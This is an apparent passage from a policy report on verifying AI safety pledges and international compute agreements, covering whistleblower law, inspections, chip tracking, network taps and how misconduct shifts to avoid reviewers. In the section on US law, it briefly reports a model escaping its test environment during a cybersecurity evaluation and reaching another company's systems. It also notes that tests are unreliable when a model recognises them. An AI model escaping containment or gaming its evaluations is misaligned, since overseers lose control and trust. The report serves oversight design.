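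Across countries, from 2011 to 2022, one additional letter raised repression of civil society groups by 6.5% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are. It raised a separate measure of reprisals against people who cooperate with UN human rights bodies by 24.3% of a standard deviation. Steinert and Smidt also surveyed 66 groups in 15 countries, whose ratings of their relations with the government fell by about 95% of a standard deviation after a letter named them. In press reports on 70 Indian groups, they found that the risk of repression rose by 47% of a standard deviation after a letter. The cross-country backlash appeared in both democracies and autocracies.

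One objection is that the UN writes more letters to governments that are already becoming harsher. Steinert and Smidt addressed this by using the number of new UN experts, who send fewer letters while they learn the job. That number should have nothing to do with events in any one country, but it is the same for every country in a given year, so a worldwide trend in repression could still distort the result. The other two comparisons also have weaknesses. Only 13.6% of the groups answered the survey, and its result was not statistically significant in some of the simpler models. Journalists may also pay more attention to a group once the UN has named it. The three comparisons have different flaws but support the same conclusion, which makes a fairly strong case that naming complainants endangers them.

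Steinert and Smidt recommend that the UN withhold names as standard practice and accept anonymous complaints. But the UN can't write a letter demanding a prisoner's release without naming the prisoner. Reviewers of AI pledges would rarely face this problem, because the usual remedy is to run a missing test or correct a declaration, and neither requires a name. They can therefore keep sources anonymous with little drawback, except when a source needs help against retaliation.

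Leaving out an insider's name may not be enough to protect them. If a published finding describes a meeting that three people attended, the company has three suspects. Reviewers can instead use a tip to decide which records to request, ask several teams for the same records, and publish only what those records show. They can also make random visits. If they make nine for every visit that follows a tip, the company can infer only a 10% chance from the visit alone that somebody spoke.

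### Legal protection for AI staff in late 2026

California's SB 53 is the most specific law in force. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove with strong evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

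SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. The limit matters because the people most likely to see misconduct move out of reviewers' sight, such as data centre technicians, purchasing staff and contractors, generally don't have such jobs. California's general whistleblower law should still protect other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

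Most US state laws protect whistleblowers only when they report legal violations, though New York is an exception, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI notes that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while regulators had not yet dealt with many of the risks that worried them. In a recent incident, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

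The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can still send them follow-up questions. The EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and an employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that the punishment wasn't retaliation. The directive offers no reward. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the office but probably couldn't rely on European employment law after being fired.

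The proposed federal law would fill much of the American gap. Six senators, three from each party, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect people who report violations of law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. The National Whistleblower Center lists the remedies as reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, and says that no employment contract could waive these rights.

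LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, records no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee the day it was introduced. Also in June, its main sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the bill's best chance of a vote. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September.

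Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want three changes. One of them, Karl Koch, runs an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral, but each change addresses a pressure that AI companies really can apply:

- The bill would make a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower without punishing the company for imposing it. Employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable still obey it. An SEC rule already treats the agreement itself as a violation, and one case under the rule led to an $18 million penalty.
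- Unpaid outside testers would have no protection, although a company can cut off their access when they find something embarrassing. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says the bill does cover independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues credit that to the defence bill version.
- The bill doesn't clearly forbid a company to take back an employee's shares. One added sentence would settle the matter.

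### Company policies and reported retaliation

The concern about shares comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024, when he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even employees who keep their shares may find them hard to sell, since many private AI companies decide when and on what terms staff can sell.

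Companies have since improved their written policies. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A reviewer can't check a policy that the company doesn't share, and an employee considering a report may not want to ask for a copy.

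Several dismissals have raised doubts about how companies treat people who speak up, though every case is disputed:

- In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said this had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.
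- In June a former xAI engineer sued the company. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot, Grok. He now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).
- In October three former OpenAI employees alleged that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, as reported by Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

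Neither outsiders nor most current employees can tell from these accounts who is right, and that uncertainty is enough to frighten the employees. Reviewers could reduce it by tracking what happens to everyone who uses a channel and publishing the totals. If 10% of employees leave in a normal year but 40% of those who report a concern do, the company needs to explain the difference, even if it can give a reason for each departure. With only a handful of reports, though, such a gap could easily be due to chance.

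### Across borders and under authoritarian governments

A company's employee can turn to a government for protection. But a government that breaks a pledge controls the police and the courts, and it can treat a report to foreign inspectors as treason. The draft treaty between the United States and China by Scher and colleagues relies on whistleblowers to find hidden chips and to help check limits on research. Relying on whistleblowers would be especially hard in China.

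The first obstacle for insiders is contacting reviewers privately. Baker and colleagues note that ordinary tools for private communication, such as the Tor network, don't protect someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose screen a camera can see. These tools may still be enough for employees who aren't closely watched. For the others, Baker and colleagues prefer the regular visits they also propose for interviews. Because everyone makes these visits, making one reveals nothing.

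These visits would take little of inspectors' time at AI developers. If all 5,000 technical staff at the top companies made two 20-minute visits a year, inspectors would spend about 3,300 hours on them, roughly the working time of two people. But TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have about 100,000 employees each, so reviewers would have to choose whom to see. Some groups are small enough to cover almost completely. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, the people a violator might need to defeat monitoring devices built into chips.

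Private contact does less to protect insiders from retaliation afterwards. A government can punish everyone on a project if it learns that one of them talked, and it can threaten relatives. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest offering asylum or refugee status. This could persuade someone with decisive evidence and no close family at home, as long as they can leave the country. No Iraqi scientist had taken up a similar offer before the 2003 invasion began.

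Asylum also creates a political problem. If the United States offered residence to any Chinese researcher who reported a violation, China could reasonably see the offer as a way to recruit its best AI scientists. The offer would be less suspicious, but also less attractive, if researchers went to a neutral country and were barred from AI work for a rival for some years. Asylum is best kept for the rare person who must flee. Regular private contact is more useful day to day, but it needs the host state's consent, and a state that intends to cheat has a reason to refuse.

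### False reports, trade secrets and espionage

A reward gives people a reason to invent violations, and a rival company or state could plant a false report to trigger an intrusive inspection. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only when reviewers can independently confirm an allegation. Reviewers should keep an accusation private until they confirm it. They should punish deliberate lies but not honest mistakes, since an employee who sees only part of what is happening will often misread it.

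A popular channel produces a lot of work even when nobody lies. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. An AI review body with a staff of 20 would need a quick way to set aside such reports. It could, for example, ask each person for one detail that reviewers can check against existing records.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because useful evidence is often confidential. Since 2016, American law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower protection, the law doesn't cover dangers that are still legal. It also doesn't specify which documents an employee may copy. Setting that rule in advance makes it easier to avoid disputes over sensitive information like the one at OpenAI.

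Baker and colleagues propose that the company and the reviewers agree on such a rule. Employees could describe a suspected violation in enough detail for reviewers to investigate it, but they could hand over models, data or code only through a system designed to keep them secret. For example, an employee might report that the March training run continued on a contractor's cluster under another project name. Reviewers could then ask for that cluster's logs without learning how the model works.

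When a pledge is between states, a private conversation with an inspector could be cover for spying. The inspector could ask a foreign engineer about military projects or offer money for code. As in interviews, an agreed list of questions limits this, provided employees can tell their employer when an inspector strays from it. But if employees are free to discuss their visits, a government could order all of them to do so and look for the person whose account differs. Inspectors could make this harder by asking everyone the same questions and accepting only a yes or no during the visit. An engineer who reported a violation could then describe the same conversation as one who had nothing to report.

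## Combining the remedies for a company and for rival states

Combining remedies lets reviewers use one to check a lead from another. They usually need logs, a chip count or a visit to confirm an engineer's report. A jump in a building's power use may mean a new data centre or a new cold store, and an inspector can tell which. Combining remedies also helps because each has different gaps. Registers miss chips sold before the registers began, satellites miss small sites, and insiders sometimes stay silent out of loyalty.

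Avoiding one remedy can also expose a violator to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have done such work, so the state might have to hire one of them, and that company's staff could report the project.

Most proposals for AI agreements combine remedies. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations and five protect whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models its mix of chip monitoring, cloud records, audits and challenge inspections on the chemical weapons regime, which it credits with making secret programmes hard to maintain without detection. But Syria kept undeclared munitions for more than a decade under that regime, so combining many remedies does not guarantee that violations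 will be detected.

### What three checks catch together

Suppose inspections catch a violation 50% of the time, chip counts catch it 40% of the time and insiders report it 30% of the time. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. With a $20 million fine, the 79% chance of detection makes the expected penalty $15.8 million, enough to deter a violation worth $10 million to the developer. With inspections alone, the expected penalty would be $10 million, the same as the gain.

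Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer obtains the reviewers' file, which shows where inspectors will go, which chips they will count and which employee has been talking to them. With the file, it can defeat all three checks. The violation then goes undetected 53% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.21), the expected penalty falls to about $9.5 million, and the shortcut becomes profitable again.

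| Arrangement | Chance that the violation escapes |
| --- | --- |
| three independent checks | 21% |
| the same, with a 40% chance of a leak | 53% |
| a fourth check added, which catches 30% | 49% |
| three checks, with the chance of a leak cut to 20% | 37% |
| three checks that each watch a different route | 70% |

Guarding the file helps far more here than adding a fourth check. With a 40% chance of a leak, no number of extra checks could bring the escape rate below 40%.

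The last row matters most for displacement. The effects of the three remedies multiply only when all three cover the same activity. If inspectors watch only data centres, chip counts cover only contractors and the reporting channel covers only foreign offices, the developer uses the route where its risk is 30%.

### Four subgoals and six layers

Baker and colleagues build this reasoning into the most complete scheme so far for combining remedies. They start from the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness and divide verification into four subgoals:

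- Accuracy: the developer really did the training or other work it declared.
- Compliance: the declared models, data and code obey the rule.
- Full use of known sites: declared data centres do no large undeclared jobs.
- No hidden sites: nobody has a large undeclared data centre, or an equivalent collection of scattered chips.

A violator needs to defeat only one subgoal, so the regime is roughly as strong as its weakest one. If reviewers would catch 95% of false test results but only 20% of hidden data centres, a sensible violator would build a hidden data centre. The exception is that a developer could split a violation, taking half the computing for a forbidden run from unlogged hours at a known site and half from a hidden site, so that each part stays below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the limit for each subgoal to guard against this.

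They then describe six layers. Each is a set of similar methods that covers all four subgoals, so in principle it could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features on chips | chips sign records of their own work | basic versions exist; secure ones need research | attackers have often broken such features |
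| Network taps | separate devices record data passing between chips | needs research and new equipment | reviewers must work out from the traffic what job ran |
| Sensors | power meters show how hard chips worked, and trusted chips rerun samples | needs research and new equipment | too imprecise for small violations |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff choose to report | could start soon | a violator can pick a few loyal people |
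| Interviews | staff let something slip | could start soon | some people lie well |
| National intelligence | agencies spy on suspects | already in use | other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers also protect one another. A state trying to defeat the security features on a chip might need hardware specialists to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them could reveal the effort.

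The chip layer would reveal the most, but it is the hardest to repair. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Manufacturers can't fix some flaws once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps are still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a data centre's traffic, but does not cover hidden sites. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how reviewers could use such records without reading them all. The taps would give reviewers only digital fingerprints of the traffic. Reviewers would later pick some at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching originals inside a sealed testing facility. Since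 the owner can't know in advance which records they will pick, it would have to keep all of them accurate.

Reviewers must also be able to trust the monitoring devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest randomly selecting one in every thousand finished devices and examining it in great detail. If someone has tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If they have tampered with 100, the chance is only about 10%, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

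### Where Harack and colleagues differ

Harack and colleagues put less weight on personnel checks. They value how quickly states could set these up, but consider them too unreliable, and too risky for secrets, to support an agreement alone. For hardware, they prefer devices outside the chip, which engineers might design and install in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take years to spread.

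Their plan also relies on a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. One state would send in its records, the other would run tests on them, and only the results would leave the centre. Harack and colleagues are not certain that anyone can build such a centre.

They judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today. A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year, and wider coverage would take one to three years. These estimates allow for rapid progress in algorithms and for training spread across many small sites, so they are less optimistic than they may look. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about data centres, but Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

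The record supports the doubts about personnel. Thousands of Soviet scientists kept quiet for years, and Iraqi scientists who told the truth could not convince anyone. Yet an agreement signed next month would have to depend heavily on people, because the hardware doesn't exist. It should therefore promise less at first. States could begin with notices, interviews and visits, and add stricter limits as the hardware arrives.

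### A company that pledges to test every model

Suppose a developer pledges to test every model for dangerous abilities before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. A promise to run one particular test would be fairly easy to check. According to Baker and colleagues, if a rule only requires certain work, reviewers just have to confirm that the work took place. A pledge to test every model is harder to check because reviewers must also look for models the developer never mentioned.

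| Misconduct moves to another | Example | Remedy | Who must consent | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| place | staff use an untested model on a cluster that auditors don't visit | a register of clusters and random checks of the models on them | the developer and any landlord | a few unlisted chips |
| time | staff use a model for six weeks before its test | a resident evaluator, and a fingerprint deposited when training ends | the developer | models that staff try out during training |
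| method | the developer calls a new model a minor update, or runs a feeble test | a broad mandate, a log of changes to model weights, and some secret test questions | the developer | dangers that nobody knows how to test for |
| organisation | a contractor uses the model on the developer's behalf | the same terms in every contract, payment records, and a reporting channel for contractors' staff | the developer and its contractors | independent firms that made no pledge |
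| country | a foreign subsidiary uses the model on rented chips | a pledge that binds the whole group, and a check of cloud bills | the developer, the cloud company and sometimes the host government | countries whose laws keep auditors out |

The combined remedies depend heavily on fingerprints. Suppose staff use 200 versions of the developer's models in a year and four have not been tested. If auditors pick 40 versions at random from a complete list and ask for their test results, they have a 59% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the developer leaves those four off the list, the chance is zero however many versions the auditors pick.

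A tip can fill that gap. An engineer might report that the team's coding assistant improved a lot in March, although the company declared no new model. Auditors could then fingerprint the models answering staff requests that week and interview the people who maintain them. Software could also search the company's code for unlisted models and pass on only what it flags. Scher proposes this kind of automated code review for companies that do high-risk research, but warns that outsiders would struggle to confirm that the right review ran every time.

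The developer would have to define "use" before any of this could work, because engineers constantly try out half-trained models and a full test each time would be impractical. A workable definition might exempt brief trials by the training team but require the test before anyone else gets access, or before the model can change the company's code. Misconduct could still move into the exempt trials, so auditors should record how long those trials last.

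Test quality will probably remain the largest gap. Scher notes that the field lacks methods that stay reliable when a model can recognise a test. Auditors can confirm that the developer ran the promised test on the right model, but that model may still be dangerous.

Nearly every remedy in the table depends on the developer's consent. A voluntary review is quick to set up, but the developer can withdraw when the findings become awkward. A fixed-term contract would help, especially if it let the auditor make an early withdrawal public. A law would be better, because it could also compel cloud companies to hand over records.

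### Two rival states that pledge to announce large training runs

Suppose two rival states agree to notify each other before anyone in their territory starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The pledge allows such runs and sets no safety standard, so reviewers can mostly skip the compliance subgoal. They need to know whether the notices are accurate and whether any are missing.

| Misconduct moves to another | Example | Remedy | Who must consent | What remains open |
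| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| place | a state trains a model at a hidden data centre | chip tracking, satellites, intelligence and tips | nobody for satellites; chipmakers and their governments for tracking | small or well-hidden sites |
| time | a state sends its notice after the run has finished | continuous power or network records with dated fingerprints | the host state | runs that began before the agreement |
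| method | a state splits a run in two, or adds most of the training later | a rule that counts linked runs and later training together, and reruns of sampled jobs | both states | better algorithms and heavier use of finished models |
| organisation | a military laboratory or private company trains the model | a pledge that covers everyone under the state's control, with staff interviews and visits | the host state | secret military sites |
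| country | a state trains the model in a friendly country | export conditions, and a ban on training where inspectors can't go | the third country and both states | countries that stay outside the agreement |

Hidden sites are the weakest point. At the chip speed used in earlier examples, 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and 10,000 would take about ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 chips, but a state might carry out an unannounced run at a smaller site that its rival never found.

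Reviewers can save effort by exempting chips that could not support such a run, as Scher and Thiergart propose. A site with 100 chips would need about 80 years to complete one, so it is no concern by itself. Hundreds of such sites working together would be a concern, so the exemption should apply only if the owner has no others.

The two states have no shared court, so they need to agree in advance how to handle suspicious findings. Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity: ask for clarification, investigate the particular site, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary shutdown, and impose part of a penalty. If one state's satellites spotted large cooling towers on a small building, that state could first ask what the building was for. If the other state said the chips inside served customers, inspectors could check whether the network connections were fast enough for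 a large training run.

Some alarms will be false. *A system overview* notes that a stray cosmic ray can cause a mismatched fingerprint, as cheating can. The agreement will collapse if every fault counts as a violation, but cheating becomes safer if officials can always blame a fault. The draft therefore calls for testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common.

A government might also blame a company for a secret run. Baker and colleagues suggest judging the government partly by whether it reports the violation, since it should usually notice one on its own territory before foreigners do. That seems fair for a run on 100,000 chips, but less fair for one at a small site that is hard to find.

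A state can use satellites and intelligence to monitor another state without its permission. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use such methods and forbade interference with them. An AI agreement could copy those terms. Aircraft would need access to the other state's airspace.

### Legal power, secrecy, retaliation and cost

A government can compel a company to open its offices and keep its records, and a court can punish it for refusing. No one has that power over rival states, which have to consent to each step and can withdraw. Remedies that rely on continuing access, such as staff registers, resident evaluators, interviews and broad mandates, therefore work better for companies.

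Leaks are also a harder problem for states than for companies. A company mainly fears that its weights and methods will reach a competitor, and being able to sue the auditor over a leak gives it some protection. A state also has military secrets, and winning a lawsuit wouldn't undo a leak. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that visiting inspectors see less. This costs little if a government does it before building the data centres.

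A law can forbid a company from retaliating against insiders, but it offers them little protection from the government that enforces it. Protected reporting will therefore produce more reports about companies than about secret state projects. A report from inside a secret state project would be more valuable, though, because there are few other ways to discover the project.

The largest cost is probably equipment. *A system overview* sets a target of less than 10% of the price of the hardware being monitored, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, so monitoring them should cost less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. Ten evaluators paid $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, which a leading developer could easily afford. Salaries are a bigger problem for an international body, because its member states may object to paying an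 inspector ten times the usual rate. They could lend the body their own specialists instead, but those specialists' careers would still depend on their governments.

Chip tracking, satellites and export conditions work better for states than for a company. A company's auditor can't order TSMC to report its sales or a satellite agency to take pictures, though it could buy commercial images. Inspections at short notice could work for either. A company can accept them in a contract, while rival states would probably insist on equal numbers of visits and on keeping some sites off limits.

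### Measuring displacement within a review regime

Reviewers of AI pledges should be able to tell whether they are deterring misconduct or moving it. Researchers in the Ghana experiments could tell because they chose at random how many polling stations observers would cover. Reviewers of AI pledges could also vary their coverage at random.

Suppose a dozen developers agree to audits of their projects. Reviewers openly watch 30% of projects at six developers chosen at random and 70% at the other six. They also secretly check a small sample of the remaining projects at all twelve. At the lightly watched developers, they find breaches in 2% of the watched projects and 10% of the others, or 7.6% overall (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10). At the heavily watched developers, they find breaches in 2% of the watched projects and 16% of the others, or 6.2% overall.

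Heavier coverage cut total breaches by 1.4 percentage points. If the breach rate among unwatched projects had stayed at 10%, the total would have fallen by 3.2 points, to 4.4%. Displacement cancelled more than half of that potential reduction. An auditor who looked only at the watched projects would have found a 2% breach rate in every case and missed both effects.

Twelve developers are too few for a firm result, since one careless developer could produce the whole difference. Reviewers could gain more evidence by changing each developer's coverage at random every quarter. Managers might then delay misconduct until a quarter with less coverage, so some of the secret checks should include old records.

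Reviewers have to keep developers from learning what the secret sample covers, or developers could move misconduct outside it. Reviewers can still tell developers that hidden checks exist. Baker and colleagues suggest letting outsiders examine some details of a verification system and keeping others confidential, so that both known and unknown methods deter violations.

Two independent checks can also give a rough estimate of how much misconduct both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by checking how many fish in a second catch were also in the first. Suppose insiders report 12 breaches and random audits find 10, with 4 on both lists. The audits found a third of the breaches that insiders reported (4 ÷ 12). If they found a third of all breaches, there were about 30, and 12 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if neither check can detect breaches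 at a hidden site.

Reviewers also need some measure that the party under review doesn't control. Satellite readings served this purpose for air pollution, and for states under an AI pledge, the measure could be chip sales or heat from buildings. Scher suggests testing models for gains in ability that the declared training doesn't explain. A developer that declares a small update but releases a far better model may have done undeclared training or found a new method. Researchers can't yet predict abilities well enough to tell which happened, so an unexplained jump should lead to questions rather than a penalty.

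### Limits on the reviewers

A body that knew where every large data centre was, what work it did and who worked there could do a lot of harm. Its information could enable repression, or an auditor could sell a release date to a competitor. Scher considers whistleblower programmes among the least risky remedies in this respect.

The simplest protection is to collect less information. Baker and colleagues would leave small projects alone and deny reviewers access to the underlying models and data. In *A system overview*, sensors at a data centre's boundary would send reviewers only an alarm. On-site inspectors would work in teams with varied backgrounds so that members could watch one another.

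Powers to stop AI systems need stricter limits than powers to inspect them. Under some proposals, chips would shut down unless they regularly received a new licence, so whoever issues the licences could switch off a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder version in which the chips' owner issues its own licences and reviewers can only see that it has done so.

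Hidden flaws in a device's security processor, whether accidental or deliberate, could let one side secretly approve forbidden work. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each build a security processor for the device, and that the device lock itself if the two disagree. But this might also let either bloc disable the other's chips by making its own processor disagree, so the devices would need some way to recover.

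Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from preparing for them, but also from checking whether they measure danger or seek trade secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest using published tests to check what the secret ones measure, though they treat this as a question for research. Until that is resolved, a third party that both sides trust could read the secret questions first.

Scher suggests that searches be approved by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. Because a developer could delete files while reviewers wait for approval, reviewers could be allowed to order the developer to preserve evidence immediately. They would still need a judge's permission to open it and the agreement of several parties to shut anything down.
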